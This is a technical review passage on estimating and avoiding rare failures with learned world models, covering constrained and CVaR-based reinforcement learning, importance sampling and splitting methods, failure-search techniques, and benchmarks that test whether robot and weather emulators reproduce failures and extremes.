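The multiplier λ (unrelated to the λ in the critic's target) converts cost into units of reward. It increases while the cost exceeds the limit and otherwise decreases towards zero. If the model omits falls, it predicts zero cost for the shortcut, and no value of the multiplier can make the policy avoid it. Wang and colleagues accordingly place SafeDreamer at the evaluation and planning stage of their loop, after the stages where a model can lose a hazard.

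The limit applies to average cost, so it can also permit a rare fall that the model predicts correctly. If each fall has a cost of 1, the shortcut has an expected cost of 0.001, while the limit in most of SafeDreamer's image-based experiments was 2 per episode. Huang and colleagues did not set the limit to zero because the cost model can predict a small positive cost even in a completely safe state, and then no plan would meet the limit. For a rare hazard, that error could be larger than the true expected cost.

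Compressing large values can make a critic underestimate a rare cost, just as it can a rare loss of reward. SafeDreamer's critics average ln(cost + 1) and then convert the result back. If a cost of 2,000 occurs with probability 0.001, the expected cost is 2, but even a perfectly trained critic returns about 0.008. With a cost of 1 per fall at the same probability, the critic returns 0.0007 instead of 0.001, a much less serious error.

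Across five image-based tasks in the Safety-Gymnasium benchmark, the imagination-trained version earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, an earlier constrained agent, with 94.3 per cent less cost. Two racing tasks compared it with the unmodified DreamerV3:

| Task | SafeDreamer reward | DreamerV3 reward | SafeDreamer cost | DreamerV3 cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FormulaOne | 25.3 | 32.2 | 0.43 | 56.36 |
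| Car-Racing | 763.1 | 775.1 | 0.04 | 580.1 |

The reductions are large, but DreamerV3 received no information about costs, and its scores show how common the hazards were. In Car-Racing, each step on which a wheel skidded incurred a cost of 1, and DreamerV3 totaled 580 per episode. In the Safety-Gymnasium tasks that *SB-TRPO* (2025) selected, violations include touching or moving hazards and exceeding speed limits. A cost head has many examples of such events to learn from. The Safety-Gymnasium evaluations also averaged only ten episodes, far too few to measure a one-in-a-thousand accident.

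Huang and colleagues report two other results relevant to rare hazards. When they removed the reconstruction loss, the cost did not fall, which suggests that the latent state had lost information the cost head needed. They also found that a planner with a perfect simulator still struggled among moving obstacles, which they attribute to its short horizon and lack of a cost critic.

*VLM-SAFE* (2025) works from a fixed log, using DreamerV3 to generate rollouts with safety estimates and training a driving policy on them. *SafeDojo* (2026) uses imagined rewards and collision costs to train a robot policy that follows language instructions. It counts an episode as a safe success only if the robot completes the task without any collision cost.

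### Caution at every step

Static CVaR, which applies to the return of a whole episode, can make an agent abandon its plan. In an example from Gagne and Dayan, an agent's first action gives a reward of 2 with probability 0.9 and otherwise leads to a second choice. The second choice is between a reward of 0 and a gamble that gives 1 with probability 0.9 and −2 with probability 0.1. At the start, CVaR at 10 per cent is 0.7 for a plan to gamble and 0 for a plan to accept the 0, so the agent plans to gamble. But once it reaches the second choice, the gamble's CVaR is −2, so it accepts the 0.

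The plan changes because, when the agent first decides, the outcomes of the second choice make up the entire worst 10 per cent, so CVaR averages over all of them. The agent can stay consistent by raising α from 0.1 to 1 when it reaches the second choice. More generally, a planner can solve the static problem by adding a variable to the state, as *Risk-Sensitive Markov Decision Processes with Long-Run CVaR Criterion* (2022) explains.

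The other solution, which 1R2R uses, is to apply CVaR again at every step:

V(s) = r + γ CVaR_α[V(s′)].

Step-by-step CVaR keeps plans consistent and needs no extra variable, but its caution compounds. Suppose the robot slips on 1 per cent of crossings and 1 per cent of slips end in a fall. The overall fall probability is then 0.0001, the shortcut's average value is +0.80, and its static CVaR at 1 per cent is −19. Step-by-step CVaR at 1 per cent treats both the slip and the fall as certain, which gives −2,000. Gagne and Dayan show a similar case in which an agent accepts a sure loss of 4 to avoid a remote chance of losing 5. Rigter and colleagues used milder levels, from 0.5 to 0.9, partly because of this compounding. They scored their policies by static CVaR because it is unclear how to evaluate the step-by-step kind.

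Risk-averse agents can also lose much of their ordinary reward. The 1R2R policy lost about 21 per cent of the average return in currency exchange, and SafeDreamer lost about the same share of reward in FormulaOne. In a pushing task where obstacles lay close to the useful routes, the planners in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost* reduced collisions by roughly 40 per cent but reached the goal less often.

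Whether this caution is worthwhile depends on why the builder wants it. If the penalty of 2,000 already covers all the harm from a fall, a company with many robots does best by maximising the average, and CVaR would make it turn down profitable crossings. CVaR makes more sense if one fall would end the project, or if the builder suspects that the model's estimate of the risk is too low. In the second case, the builder can choose α according to how large an error to guard against. If the true fall rate is 0.001 and the long way is worth 0, static CVaR at 10 per cent keeps the robot off the shortcut even when the model's estimate of the rate is up to 20 times too low. At 1 per cent, it does so for estimates up to 200 times too low.

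## Estimating rare-event probabilities inside a learned simulator

A company with many robots may want to know how often an accident will happen, as well as how to avoid it. If a robot falls down the stairs and lands on a person once in a million crossings, a fleet that makes a million crossings a year will have about one such accident a year on average. Such an accident develops over many steps, so usually no single output of the world model gives its probability, and the builder has to estimate it from rollouts.

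The simplest way is to count how many of N rollouts contain the accident. If its probability is p, the typical error of the estimate, as a share of p, is

√((1 − p)/(Np)).

Estimating an accident probability of p = 10⁻⁶ with a relative error of 10 per cent takes about 100 million rollouts, of which about 100 contain the accident. At 23 seconds per rollout, the speed of the neutral world model for driving, one machine would need 73 years. Even much more common failures take many rollouts to count. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) reports a failure rate of 3.6 in 10,000 for a policy on the four-legged robot Go2, so observing 100 failures takes about 280,000 rollouts.

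### Importance sampling

Importance sampling draws rollouts from a changed model in which the event is common, then counts each one for less. If p(x) is the probability of rollout x in the original model and q(x) its probability in the changed one, the estimate is

(1/N) Σ 1_E(xᵢ) × p(xᵢ)/q(xᵢ),

where 1_E is 1 if the rollout contains the event and 0 otherwise. Suppose the builder raises the model's fall probability from 0.001 to 0.5. Half of the rollouts then contain a fall, each fall counts as 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and the average is still 0.001. A relative error of 10 per cent now takes 100 rollouts instead of about 100,000.

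In a rollout of T steps, the weight is a product of one ratio per step:

W = Π p(xₜ | xₜ₋₁)/q(xₜ | xₜ₋₁).

Such products quickly become unmanageable as rollouts get longer. Suppose the model adds standard Gaussian noise to the robot's sideways motion at every step, and the noise at one step decides whether the robot falls. The builder doesn't know which step it is, so the changed model shifts the noise towards the edge by half a standard deviation at every step. Each unnecessary shift multiplies the number of rollouts required by about e^0.25, or 1.28. The 15 unnecessary shifts in a 16-step rollout multiply it by about 43, and the 49 in a 50-step rollout multiply it by about 209,000.

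The estimate will also usually be too low, making the stairs look safer than the model predicts. The combined weight from those 49 shifts averages 1, but its median is 0.002, and a typical batch contains none of the few enormous weights that raise the average to 1.

The builder therefore has to change the right steps in the right way, which means coordinating changes to a whole chain of conditional distributions, as Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They did this in language models by adjusting the model's parameters, and tested it on more than 300 events, some as rare as one in a billion.

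In *Towards accurate extreme event likelihoods from diffusion model climate emulators*, Manshausen, Brenowitz and colleagues (2026) applied importance sampling to cBottle, a diffusion model that generates global weather maps. They steered it towards tropical cyclones near Miami and weighted each map by its probability without steering divided by its probability with steering. At full strength, nearly every map contained a cyclone, but the weights varied widely even between similar maps, so the team reduced the steering to a tenth of full strength. At the strictest detection threshold, they found 38 cyclones in the steered maps and 6 in about the same number of unsteered ones, but the relative error fell only from 41 to 34 per cent. Plain sampling would reach the same error with about 45 per cent more maps, while generating and weighting each steered map took 33 times as much computation as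 generating a plain one.

Subedi, Reichelt and colleagues (2026) obtained much larger gains in *Steering Diffusion Models to Rare Events with Sequential Monte Carlo*. Their method, DireSMC, steers a population of samples and updates each sample's weight at every denoising step. When the effective sample size drops too low, it copies samples with large weights, discards those with small ones and gives all the remaining samples the average weight. This stops a few samples from dominating the estimate. Subedi and colleagues prove that poor steering makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it.

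In a test on a climate emulator, DireSMC estimated the probability of a July in the Pacific Northwest that is both extremely hot and extremely dry. The reference probabilities came from about ten million plain samples of the same emulator.

| Reference probability | Estimate divided by reference | Relative error of one run | Speed-up over plain sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.00314 | 0.97 | 7% | 9 times |
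| 0.000212 | 0.99 | 11% | 47 times |
| 0.0000139 | 1.04 | 8% | 1,413 times |

Ten million samples contain only about 139 of the rarest events, so the reference value for those events is uncertain by about 8 per cent. The emulator generates an average map for a single month rather than a sequence of states, so steering a robot's rollout towards a fall many frames ahead would probably be harder.

### Splitting the path to an event

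Splitting leaves the model's dynamics unchanged and restarts the rollouts that come closest to the event. The builder first defines a series of levels, such as a wheel 50, 40 and 30 centimetres from the edge. Rollouts from the normal starting point show how often the robot reaches the first level. The program saves the states in which it did so, starts new rollouts from them and counts how many reach the second level before the robot recovers. It repeats this up to the event itself, whose probability is the product

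P(E) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₘ.

Suppose an event with probability one in a million is divided into six levels, each reached from the previous one with probability 0.1. With n independent rollouts per level, the relative variance of each estimated probability is 0.9/(0.1n), or 9/n. These approximately add, giving 54/n for the product. A relative error of 10 per cent means a relative variance of 0.01, so n = 5,400. The whole estimate takes 32,400 rollouts, about 3,000 times fewer than plain sampling. The spacing of the levels matters little, since 14 levels with a probability of about 0.37 each would take about 33,000 rollouts.

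Real cases are less favourable because the rollouts are not independent. If all 5,400 rollouts at the last level descend from the same three slips, they provide little more information than three samples. The calculation also assumes that every saved state at a level is equally likely to lead to the next level. If only one in a hundred leads there, the program needs to save enough states to include several that do.

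Splitting also needs an event that the robot approaches gradually. If a wheel breaks without warning, no earlier state is closer to the accident than any other, and restarting rollouts from those states doesn't help. The levels don't have to be distances, though. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) uses a related method for text, shifting sampling effort towards promising partial responses.

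### Cyclones inside a neural emulator

In *Conditional Tropical Cyclogenesis Rates via Rare-Event Sampling in a Neural Weather Emulator*, Schreck, Chapman and colleagues (2026) used a form of splitting called forward flux sampling to estimate how often disturbances over the Atlantic develop into strong tropical storms or hurricanes. They ran all the simulations in SDL-WXFormer, a neural network that predicts global weather six hours ahead and adds random noise at each step. Without that noise, every restart from a given state would end the same way, so splitting would not work in a deterministic model such as MuZero's.

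The levels were the air pressure at the storm's centre, which falls as a storm strengthens: 1,000, 987.2, 984.7, 981.2 and finally 975 hectopascals (hPa). The estimated rate is

k = Φ × P₁ × P₂ × P₃ × P₄,

where Φ is the number of disturbances per simulated day that reach 1,000 hPa, and each P is the probability of reaching the next level before the disturbance weakens back to its original state. For each starting date, Schreck and colleagues collected 2,000 disturbances at the first level, then ran restarts until 2,000 had succeeded at each later one. The table shows three of the 98 starting times, each named after a hurricane that formed soon afterwards.

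| Starting state | Φ per day | P₁ | P₂ | P₃ | P₄ | Rate per day | Rate from direct counting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earl | 0.084 | 0.26 | 0.68 | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.0031 | 0.0036 |
| Fiona | 0.100 | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.28 | 0.0166 | 0.0137 |
| Ian | 0.125 | 0.66 | 0.89 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.0023 | 0.0020 |

The separate probabilities also show where development tends to stop. For Earl, most disturbances failed at the first stage, whereas for Ian they easily reached 984.7 hPa and then stalled. A similar table for a robot could show whether it rarely falls because it seldom slips or because it usually recovers.

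Across all 98 starting times, from 21 August to 8 October 2022, the rate ranged from 0.000026 to 0.017 per day. Splitting was between 3 and 140 times as efficient as direct counting, with the largest gains where storms were rarest. The geometric mean of these gains was 14, far below the factor of 3,000 in the idealised example, partly because the events were much more common than one in a million.

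Schreck and colleagues first set the final level at 965 hPa, but many of the storms that reached it had moved north and were no longer developing as tropical cyclones. They relaxed the level to 975 hPa and rejected storms without a warm core. Distance from the stairs could be a similarly misleading measure if the robot often passes close to the edge under full control.

The final probability comes from SDL-WXFormer alone. On average, the rate from splitting was 1.03 times the rate from direct counting, with a standard deviation of 0.15. This is good evidence that the splitting calculation works, but both rates come from the same emulator, so, as Schreck and colleagues say, the agreement does not show that either rate is right for the real atmosphere.

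### Heat waves with the emulator as a guide

*AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather* (Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues, 2025) gives the emulator a smaller role. Its method, AI+RES, simulates heat waves with PlaSim, a physics-based climate model. It uses a neural emulator, trained on 100 years of PlaSim output, only to help choose which simulations to copy.

The program starts 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July and is meant to produce extreme heat in the week starting 1 August. It can copy and stop runs every five days, but it waits at first so that the runs have time to diverge. When selection begins, the emulator makes 100 forecasts from the current state of each run, and their average temperature for the target week is the run's score. The program copies runs with high scores and stops those with low ones, keeping the total at 400. PlaSim is deterministic, so the program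 also changes each copy slightly.

The program favours each run in proportion to e^V, where V is a multiple of the run's standardised score. The final estimate weights the run by e^−V to cancel this advantage, so a run that the program favoured tenfold counts a tenth as much. If the multiple is too large, nearly all of the final runs descend from a few early ones, and if it is too small, the method is little better than plain sampling.

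Lancelin and colleagues checked the estimates for heat waves in France and the American Midwest against 50,000 plain PlaSim runs. They report return periods; an event with a 1,000-year return period has a probability of 0.001 in any one year.

| Method | Accuracy of the return periods |
|---|---|
| AI+RES, 400 PlaSim runs | Accurate up to 50,000 years |
| Plain sampling, 400 PlaSim runs | Accurate up to about 50 years |
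| Splitting by current temperature, 400 PlaSim runs | Wrongly levels off after about 100 years |
| Plain sampling, 50,000 emulator runs | Wrong even for periods of decades |

In the last row, the emulator gave the wrong frequencies on its own, but it was good enough at forecasting which PlaSim runs were heading for a heat wave. AI+RES takes the final probability from PlaSim, so a poor forecast wastes runs without biasing the result. The estimate still depends on PlaSim's accuracy, and Lancelin and colleagues did not test how well PlaSim's extremes match the real climate.

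For a return period of 10,000 years, AI+RES produced examples of extreme heat more than 100 times as efficiently as plain sampling. The gain in the precision of the estimated probability was smaller for France, peaking at a factor of 25 and falling to 10 for the rarest events. These figures exclude the compute needed to run the emulator. That compute would be small compared with that of a state-of-the-art climate model, but probably not compared with that of PlaSim, because the emulator was only about ten times faster than PlaSim and made 100 forecasts per run.

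A robotics team could divide the work in the same way. A physics simulator would run the crossings and count the falls, while the world model would predict which half-finished crossings were most likely to end in a fall. Its fall probabilities could be badly wrong as long as they ranked the crossings reasonably well.

### Searching for a failure

Sometimes a builder just wants an example of a failure, to find out what could go wrong or to add to the training data. Searching for one can take far fewer rollouts than estimating the failure's probability.

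One origin of these searches is adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Kochenderfer and colleagues introduced in 2015 for aircraft collision-avoidance systems. A reinforcement-learning program chooses the disturbances in a simulation, such as the movements of another aircraft. It is rewarded for causing a failure and penalized for choosing unlikely disturbances, so it looks for the most probable sequence of disturbances that ends in a collision.

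Seo, Veer and colleagues (2026), in *STRESSDREAM*, search inside a video world model. StressDream adjusts the diffusion model's starting noise over 10 or 20 rounds to bring about an event that the user describes in words, such as a spill. A vision-language model judges each video, and the adjustments try to raise

log P(yes) − log P(no),

where "yes" means that the video shows the event. A second objective keeps the noise similar to an ordinary Gaussian draw in its length, correlations and frequency spectrum. Without this objective, the search produced implausible videos and, in a test with a simulated car, reported failures that could not happen.

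On 100 robot action sequences that had failed in reality, StressDream raised the share of failures detected from 54 to 94 per cent. The test included no successful sequences, so it could not measure false alarms. StressDream also fine-tuned a robot policy on successful demonstrations, giving a weight of only 0.1 to those that failed in a steered video. The policy's success rate rose from 39 to 71 per cent, which suggests that the failures StressDream found were often relevant to the real robot.

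StressDream can't find failures that the world model can't generate. The original version of Vista, which had not trained on collisions, failed to show them even with steering. A version fine-tuned on collision videos matched the requested event better with plain random sampling than the original did with steering.

In *Gray Swan Factory*, Hakim and Agrawal (2026) searched for extreme cyclones using NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines physical equations with a neural network. They changed the starting weather instead of the noise. Hurricane Fiona moved north to Nova Scotia in 2022, and they looked for a small change in the atmosphere two days earlier that would have sent it into the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States, as happened with Hurricane Sandy in 2012. They used gradient descent to minimise a loss with three parts: the distance from a target intensity at the chosen location,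 the size of the initial change and the amount of rapid noise in the first hour.

After 1,000 rounds, the simulated storm turned west and reached a central pressure of 919 hPa, compared with 940 hPa for Sandy. The result depends on how strongly the loss penalises changes to the starting weather, and Hakim and Agrawal describe their choice of penalty strength as arbitrary. A penalty ten times larger gave 950 hPa, and no penalty gave 896 hPa. The model's grid was too coarse to resolve the core of a hurricane.

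### Why a found failure has no frequency

Hakim and Agrawal state that their storms are plausible, but that finding them does not show how probable they are. They ran 1,000 forecasts with random changes to the starting weather, about as large as the search's changes, and none came close to the storm the search had found. By the rule of three, the probability of such a storm under these random changes is below about 0.3 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. It could be one in a thousand or one in a billion, and real errors in the starting weather may not resemble the random changes.

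A search finds one point in the set of failures but does not measure the set's size. In the earlier flow model of the robot's height, every starting value below −3.09 produces a fall. If a search returns −3.2, that value alone does not show where the boundary is or how much probability lies beyond it.

Keeping the noise plausible does not solve this, because a very rare collision can start from noise that looks ordinary. StressDream's driving model has 921,600 noise values. Suppose a collision happens only when one combination of them is more than 4.75 standard deviations above its mean, which has a probability of about one in a million. Moving the noise that far adds about 23 to its squared length. In ordinary draws, the squared length averages 921,600 with a standard deviation of about 1,360, so the change is too small to detect.

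Adaptive stress testing gives the probability of the sequence it finds, but a failure can usually happen in many ways. A fall that can happen in 500 ways, each with a probability of 0.000002, has a total probability of 0.001, compared with 0.000002 if only one of those ways is possible. The search could return the same sequence in both cases, but the robot should avoid the shortcut only if the total is 0.001.

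A planner that rejects every action with a known failure can therefore be far too cautious. If the probability of a fall is one in a million, the shortcut has an expected value of about +0.998, but a worst-case planner would still send the robot the long way round.

A known failure can still be a good starting point for an estimate. The builder can concentrate importance sampling around it, as long as other kinds of failure can still occur in the sampled rollouts. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement* ensures this by mixing a second distribution into its proposal. If a tenth of rollouts come from the unmodified model, no rollout can have a weight above 10, even if the search missed the most common kind of fall.

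### Sampling error and simulator error

The total error of an estimate has two parts:

estimate − p_real = (estimate − p_model) + (p_model − p_real).

Importance sampling and splitting reduce sampling error, but additional rollouts don't change the simulator's own error. Suppose the real robot falls once in 1,000 crossings but the simulated robot falls once in 100,000. With five levels of probability 0.1, splitting needs 22,500 rollouts to estimate the simulator's rate within about 10 per cent. The resulting estimate is 0.00001, give or take 0.000001, which is 100 times lower than the real rate. With this estimate, the shortcut's value comes out at +0.98, so the robot takes it.

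If the model omits the fall, no rollout passes the last level and the estimate is zero. A precise estimate can also reflect a feature of the software rather than the real probability of a fall. For example, DreamerV3's probability floor is about 300 times the probability of a one-in-a-million fall.

Small errors can compound along the path to a rare event. If the model understates each of six conditional probabilities by 20 per cent, their product is about a quarter (0.8⁶) of the true value. Subedi and colleagues saw a related effect. When they used a fixed number of denoising steps, the error from taking finite steps grew as the event became rarer.

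Manshausen and colleagues tested the sampling by comparing the steered estimate with plain samples from cBottle, then tested the model by comparing both with historical weather data. The cyclone frequencies agreed in both comparisons, although the strictest threshold left few events to compare. A robot builder can seldom make the second comparison directly, because the log lacks real falls.

### Correcting the estimate with a few better runs

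A builder can in principle remove the simulator's error by running the same crossings in the simulator and in reality, then adding the average difference to the estimate, but this hardly helps when falls are rare. If the true rate is 0.001, there is a 74 per cent chance that 300 real crossings contain no fall. The measured correction would then be close to zero, even if the simulator understated the risk a hundredfold.

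The builder can learn more by correcting each stage of the path separately. Suppose the learned model predicts a slip on 2 per cent of crossings, but the robot slips on 20 of 200 real crossings with a supervisor ready to catch it. The real rate is probably between 7 and 15 per cent, so the builder can raise the model's probability for this first stage, the slip, about fivefold. The supervisor doesn't affect this estimate, because they intervene only after the slip.

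A physics simulator can correct the estimates for the later stages, which are too dangerous to test on the real robot. The builder saves states from the learned model in which the robot is sliding close to the edge, then continues them in the physics simulator. If the learned model predicts a fall from 10 per cent of these states, but the robot falls in 40 of 100 physics runs, the builder can replace 0.1 with 0.4. The uncertainty in the new figure, from about 0.31 to 0.50, is small compared with the fourfold correction.

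Together, these two corrections would raise the estimated fall rate about twentyfold. They assume that the physics simulator is accurate near the edge and that the learned model reaches realistic states there in the right proportions. If the real robot usually slides sideways but the learned model only generates forward slides, the physics runs start from the wrong states. The builder should compare the slides from the supervised crossings with those in the model before relying on the corrected estimate. When the physics simulator is fast enough, AI+RES avoids this problem by running the whole path in that simulator, although any error in the physics remains.

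## Testing whether a learned simulator reproduces failures and extremes

A builder has to find out where a learned simulator is wrong before correcting its estimates. For rare outcomes, this means testing tail fidelity, or how closely the simulator matches their real frequency, severity and causes. The test should also cover the conditions under which success turns to failure, because a planner often has to choose between similar options, such as passing 20 or 30 centimetres from the stairs.

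A simulator that gets the frequency of failures right can still lead to bad decisions if it gets their severity wrong. Suppose that half of the delivery robot's falls are down a single step, with a penalty of 100, and half are down the whole flight, with a penalty of 3,900. The average penalty is 2,000, as before. If a simulator gives falls their true probability of 0.001 but always stops the robot after one step, it estimates the shortcut's value as 0.999 − 0.001 × 100 = +0.90, and the robot takes it. The simulator also needs to reproduce the causes of falls if the builder uses it to decide what to fix. If the real falls come from water and the simulated ones from poor steering, the builder will retrain the steering, which won't prevent the real falls.

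A traffic simulator can have the same problem. Suppose a junction has 100 crashes in ten million vehicle passages, of which 60 are rear-end collisions, 30 are side-on and 10 involve a pedestrian. A simulator that produces 100 rear-end collisions in ten million passages has the right crash rate, but a car tested in it will never hit a pedestrian. The real and simulated rates must also cover the same events, because police records omit many minor collisions that a simulator would count.

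### Why a high correlation is not enough

Builders often judge a simulator by the correlation between simulated and real success rates. If four policies succeed in 20, 40, 60 and 80 per cent of real trials, but in 60, 70, 80 and 90 per cent of simulated ones, the correlation is 1, even though each policy fails only half as often in simulation. This happens because correlation doesn't change with a constant shift or a change of scale.

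Correlation also tends to be higher when the policies differ widely, since even a crude simulator can distinguish a policy that nearly always succeeds from one that nearly always fails. Success rates can also be identical when the failures differ. A policy that drops the object in 40 per cent of trials and reaches for the wrong one in 10 per cent succeeds half the time, as does a policy with those figures reversed.

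### Seven world models compared with reference trials

In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) looked for such errors in robot manipulation. They ran each policy in a reference environment and in a world model, from the same starting image, robot state and instruction. The references were two physics simulators, RoboTwin and LIBERO, and a real humanoid robot, the G1. The test was closed-loop, so the policy chose its actions from the generated images, and an error in one image could change the next action. They ran the physics-simulator trials twice to measure how much the reference results varied by chance.

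Annotators labelled each failure as one of planning, such as reaching for the wrong object, or of execution, such as dropping the right one. For each type, Zhang and colleagues calculated the share of all trials that ended in that failure. The type error is the average over the two types of

|share in the reference − share in the world model|.

Annotators also recorded the task stage at which each failure occurred. The table gives results for 20 RoboTwin tasks and five policies, with 50 reference trials for each policy on each task. The correlations are across policies, averaged over tasks.

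| World model | Correlation of success rates | Type error, in points | Correlation of failures by stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference, repeated | 0.94 | 6.1 | 0.90 |
| DW05 | 0.60 | 15.9 | 0.05 |
| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.26 | 18.4 | 0.00 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.17 | 17.1 | 0.10 |
| A2World | 0.04 | 21.1 | −0.06 |
| BWM | 0.04 | 23.6 | 0.05 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.08 | 33.5 | −0.05 |
| DreamDojo | −0.31 | 22.4 | −0.12 |

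DW05 ranked policies by success fairly well but was almost useless for comparing where they failed. The other six models had success-rate correlations below 0.3, so an ordinary test of outcomes would already have shown that they were inaccurate.

One task required the robot to arrange blocks by size. In the reference, one policy failed while grasping the smallest block in 66 per cent of trials and while placing it in 16 per cent. In DreamDojo, it failed while grasping the block in 6 per cent of trials and while placing it in 46 per cent. A developer who relied on DreamDojo would therefore try to improve placing, even though grasping was the more common failure in the reference.

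Zhang and colleagues looked for the boundary between success and failure by moving, rotating or resizing one object in small steps. They searched for neighbouring conditions whose success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points over ten trials each. Selecting pairs for a large difference tends to exaggerate that difference, so they fixed a set of 60 pairs and remeasured each one with new random seeds.

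On RoboTwin, the seven models understated the size of the change in 400 of 420 comparisons, or 95.2 per cent. In one case, a policy's success rate fell from 100 per cent to zero when a bottle's starting angle changed from −60° to −80°. Four models predicted an improvement, one predicted no change and two predicted a drop of only 20 points. Across all pairs, the best model for each kind of change got the direction right 68.5 per cent of the time for position, 59 per cent for orientation and 75.8 per cent for size. Repeating the reference gave the same direction at least 95 per cent of the time.

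The 420 comparisons are not independent, because all the models were tested on the same 60 pairs. The baseline may also understate how much the reference varies between runs. Repeating the reference altered the measured changes by only 0.5 to 2 points on average, whereas two independent batches of ten trials would typically differ by about 20 points at intermediate success rates. But the models' average errors, between 46 and 72 points, are large even compared with a 20-point difference.

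On LIBERO, some models predicted far too many failures, so a builder shouldn't assume that a world model's errors are always optimistic. In DreamDojo, three policies failed to grasp a can of soup in 98 to 100 per cent of trials, compared with 18 to 36 per cent in the reference. In another example, turning a book from 40° to 50° reduced a policy's success rate from 100 to 70 per cent, but three models predicted zero success at both angles. Such models can't locate the boundary where a policy starts to fail, because they predict failure on both sides of it.

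On the real G1, the type errors ranged from 9.2 to 23.6 points. They were lower than on RoboTwin, but the test covered only two tasks and did not repeat the reference trials.

### Training on a wider range of actions

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned all seven models on expert data, which probably contained few failures. This may explain part of the result, but they did not test it. *MiraBench* (2026) also found widespread optimism, in a different test that gave world models actions chosen to cause failure. The test covered 12 model configurations and 906 human-annotated videos. Using larger models or training them further did not reliably preserve the failures, and a video's visual quality was a weak guide to whether it followed the robot's actions.

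Training on data with more failures seems to help. In *PlayWorld*, Yin, Mei and colleagues (2026) had a robot arm collect its own data unsupervised for up to eight hours at a time. A vision-language model proposed tasks, often in unusual wording, and a general-purpose policy attempted them. The unusual wording made the policy's behaviour more varied, so the recordings included many missed grasps, slips and collisions.

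Yin and colleagues compared training on six hours of this play with training on six hours of human demonstrations. They scored predictions by LPIPS, which measures the visual difference between two images, so lower is better. For successful actions, the error was almost the same, 0.082 with play and 0.084 with demonstrations. Play reduced the error from 0.080 to 0.066 for missed grasps and from 0.090 to 0.078 for slips. Testing only on successful actions would have missed most of this improvement.

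The full model, with 30 hours of play, predicted success rates for 18 policies that had a correlation of 0.88 with the real rates. The mix of failure types also broadly matched for the policies examined in detail. Each real rate came from only 20 trials, so a policy that succeeded in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from 27 to 73 per cent. Play by human operators led to the worst policy evaluation, possibly because its variety did not resemble the policies' behaviour. If so, more varied data help only when they cover the mistakes that policies make.

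In *DreamTrue*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) improved a model without collecting new failures. Like Tu and colleagues, they generated several videos of each altered arm movement and trained the model on scores instead of real outcomes. Their scores came from a second model trained on human annotations of errors, such as an object rising even though the gripper missed it. In 160 test cases with altered actions, this training reduced the share of videos with such interaction defects from 48 to 6 per cent.

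Li and colleagues also predicted the outcomes of 240 action sequences from four policies. Across 24 combinations of policy, task and difficulty, the average error in success rate was 7.1 points, compared with 12.9 for the baseline. The overall bias was 0.42 points, or one extra success in 240. This test was easier than a closed-loop one because the actions were fixed in advance, so a faulty image could not change them.

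GE-Sim 2.0 illustrates how a physically plausible video can show the wrong outcome. It had interaction defects in only 7.5 per cent of the videos in the *DreamTrue* test, but its type error in *WorldFailBench* was 18.4 points. The comparison is rough because the two tests used different tasks and training.

All these failures are scarce in training data but common in use. The G1 policies failed in 22 to 72 per cent of real trials, so 50 trials per policy gave plenty of failures to compare. The robot studies are strong evidence that world models can distort ordinary failures, but only indirect evidence about very rare ones. If a model gets common failures wrong, it is unlikely to do better on rare ones, but even one that passes these tests may still omit rare failures entirely.

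### Weather extremes and the choice of score

Weather forecasting allows more direct tests, because researchers can compare a learned model's output with decades of observations and with good physics-based models. AI weather models typically learn from about 40 years of past weather to predict the atmosphere's next state, then make longer forecasts through rollouts.

Some studies of extremes had discouraging results. Sun and colleagues (2025) tested a model after removing strong cyclones from its training data. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found that physics-based models forecast record-breaking weather better than AI models. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, say that such studies raised the concern that AI models succeed only in conditions well represented in their training data. *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in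 Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that the AI model Pangu-Weather predicted the tracks of tropical cyclones better than physics-based models overall, but did worse on rare sudden turns, such as that of Typhoon Khanun in 2023.

Studies disagree about how well AI weather models predict extremes partly because they use different scores. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) found that a physics-based model predicted record-breaking events much more often than AI models, which in effect predict an average or median outcome. The physics-based model typically scores better when only extremes that occurred are counted, as in the study by Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, while the AI models generally score better when false alarms are penalised more heavily than misses.

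Suppose ten days out of 1,000 break a heat record. One model warns on 100 days and catches nine of the records, while another warns on eight days and catches six. Scored only on the record days, the first model is better because it misses one record and the second misses four. But the first model also raises 91 false alarms, compared with two for the second model.

| Cost of a miss, in false alarms | Total cost, frequent warnings | Total cost, few warnings |
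|---|---|---|
| 1 | 92 | 6 |
| 10 | 101 | 42 |
| 30 | 121 | 122 |
| 100 | 191 | 402 |

For the delivery robot, a false alarm means a needless detour, with a penalty of 1, while a miss can mean a fall, with a penalty of 2,000. The robot would do better with the model that produces frequent warnings. The right balance between misses and false alarms depends on the decision, so a builder shouldn't simply adopt the metric from a published benchmark.

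*Can We Trust Evaluations* also found that the models were similarly informative about extremes and differed mostly in calibration. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) used a score designed to compare how informative forecasts are, regardless of their calibration. Two AI models, GraphCast and FuXi, were the most informative about extremes in most settings, and the ranking hardly changed at record-breaking thresholds. A builder can use this information by recalibrating the forecasts, but that requires enough past extremes, and a robot's log usually has too few.

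Probabilistic AI models, which predict a range of outcomes, have done better. In *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026) found that these models beat the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble on extreme heat in all regions and at all lead times examined, and that they missed fewer records. *Beyond the record* (2026) reports that such models outperformed leading physics-based systems for most variables and lead times examined, even when conditions exceeded local historical records. These results fit the earlier explanation that models trained on squared error average over possible outcomes.

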